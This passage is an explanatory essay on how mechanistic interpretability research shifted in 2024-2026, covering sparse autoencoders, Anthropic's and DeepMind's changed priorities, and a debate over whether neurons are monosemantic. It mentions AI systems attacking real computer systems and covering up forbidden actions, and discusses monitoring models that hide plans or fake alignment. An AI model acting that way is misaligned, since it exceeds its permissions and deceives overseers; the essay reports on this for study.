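Confidence in SAEs faded in 2024 and 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), teams that mapped the same model found different features, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. For example, a feature that supposedly represented God might respond to any vaguely religious text. Researchers stopped looking for a single technique that would explain everything and began to combine many partial ones.

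Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already explained why they might accept a less ambitious goal for interpretability research. Researchers can assume that a model has a true set of concepts and try to recover it, or they can look for an imperfect account that is good enough to be useful. The team thought current SAEs were far from recovering the true concepts, and was not sure that such concepts exist. But an approximate account might still be enough to debug a strange failure or to tell whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

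The team therefore planned to study how models differ from one another, models deliberately made deceptive, and models that reason in writing before they answer. By late 2025 it had adopted what Nanda called a pragmatic approach to interpretability as a whole. Barez and colleagues associate pragmatic interpretability with proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks, such as spotting harmful requests, that stand in for a safety goal.

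Proxy tasks let researchers see early whether a method is failing, which was hard to tell from the quality of SAE features alone. But a team may get better at the proxy without getting closer to the goal. For instance, a probe that recognises harmful requests from users may be useless against a model that hides its own plans.

Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's study of SAEs on GPT-4, defended the ambitious aim of understanding networks completely. The dispute is largely about whether partial understanding brings partial benefits. Marks wrote that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should already be useful. If he is right, repeated failures on practical tasks are a bad sign for the ambitious programme too.

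For some purposes, though, partial understanding may be worth very little. Olah wanted to be able to rule out dangerous behaviour altogether, and most of the value of that research would come at the end. A funder can reasonably support such work but will have few ways to tell whether it is on course.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic had made complete understanding a long-term goal, so its change of direction was more surprising. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused on "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to describe how models think at different levels of detail, without always breaking them down into small components.

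One reason was that people may soon learn less from what models write. Many models reason in text before answering, and developers can read this text for signs of trouble. Anthropic had reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the company's tests of the model, that it was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Anthropic team therefore wanted better ways to monitor activations directly.

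Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. If models write down 80% of their bad plans and a reader catches 90% of those, the reader catches 72% of all bad plans. A weak interpretability tool that catches 20% of the unwritten plans adds 4 percentage points. If models write down only 40% of their bad plans, the reader catches 36% and the same tool adds 12 points, so interpretability can become three times as valuable even if the tools don't improve.

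Another reason was the need to investigate past incidents. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey said investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which circumstances influenced its decision. His team had put significant effort into these investigations.

Rohin Shah had suggested this use in 2023, and it is less demanding than a full audit. But outsiders can't examine Claude's activations, so they have to rely on Anthropic's account of why its own product misbehaved.

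The team also wanted to predict how training would affect a model's behaviour. Its programme still included basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

These reasons show why Anthropic wanted more from interpretability but are not evidence that its methods had become reliable. DeepMind had changed direction after disappointing results, while Lindsey stressed growing demand. Both led to similar work, and both suit a period of rapid progress in AI, since a team has less reason to begin a project that might produce useful results in ten years if it expects much more powerful systems soon. The update appeared four weeks before 2027, the year in Amodei's goal.

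### Are neurons clearer than they looked?

Seven weeks earlier, on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata had published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, one of the original circuits researchers and by then at the start-up Goodfire, argued that the ambitious programme was more promising than almost anyone believed. He claimed that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence that neurons combine unrelated concepts.

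He began with the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, a standard example of a polysemantic neuron. Cammarata now thought it detected pointed, V-like shapes. According to Hindustan Times (2026), it also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The new description therefore fits images other than the original cat faces and cars, which supports it. But *Zoom In* had also listed cat legs among the things that excite this neuron, and they are less obviously V-shaped.

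In 2023, Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. With modern AI tools, he now estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Chance alone could shift that figure by only about four percentage points either way, so its reliability depends mainly on how he decided that a neuron had one meaning.

The two percentages measure different things. Bills and colleagues scored GPT-4's descriptions of neurons, and some of those descriptions may have been poor. Cammarata's new figure is a judgement about how many main functions a neuron has. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026), a long review of the essay and the reactions to it, praises the work but warns that the jump from 1.7% is not a like-for-like comparison.

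Cammarata attributed most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related meanings one after another during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated. He had proposed both recursive generalization and superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, and said the field had bet on superposition.

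If he is right, much of the research funded since 2022 tried to solve a problem that was smaller than it seemed. SAEs could still be useful, but researchers would have less need to separate features that were never mixed at random.

Preliminary checks of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced even higher figures. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A pole is presumably either the positive or the negative direction of a neuron's activation. If so, a neuron with a different job in each direction would count as two single-job poles, and the share of neurons with only one job would be lower than 90%.

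IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose, and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. The disagreement is hard to settle because an inventive enough description could make almost any collection of things sound like one concept. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works out better than the expensive alternative, which may or may not be a single concept. A fairer test would be to write the description first and then check whether it predicts the neuron's response to new text.

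Nanda also objected that understanding what each neuron mostly does would not guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act together. This objection would apply even if the percentages were right. He said a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires in combination with one for socks. If a computation uses ten neurons, and each independently has a 70% chance of having one clear meaning, the chance that all ten do is about 3%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 35%.

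Cammarata would dispute the assumption of independence. He compares a network to a crossword, where each answer constrains its neighbours, so understanding some of the network should make the rest easier to understand. He called his essay a working hypothesis, and a more technical paper was still to come. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so outside checks are particularly important.

### The survey's answer

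On 13 November 2026, the University of Oxford announced the large review by Barez and colleagues in *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer*. They asked whether understanding how models work makes those models safer, and concluded that it is not a solution on its own. They think it could provide valuable tools for finding hidden behaviour, changing how a model represents information, correcting what it has learned, and building automated systems to help investigators.

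That is more modest than the hopes of 2021, but Barez and colleagues do not think behavioural methods are enough either. They write that training on human feedback and deliberate attacks on a model are not robust against sophisticated failures, such as a model that only pretends to be aligned. They are not sure that current mechanistic methods can deal with those failures. They treat mechanistic interpretability as one method among many, and list false confidence from a partial or mistaken explanation as one of its risks.

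They propose judging an explanation by how accurately it identifies the process behind a behaviour, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether the findings stay consistent, whether others can test them, and how easily people can understand them. An explanation can do well on one criterion and badly on another. The explanation that a neuron "detects V-shapes" is easy to understand and test, but an auditor would still need to know how much of the neuron's behaviour it leaves out.
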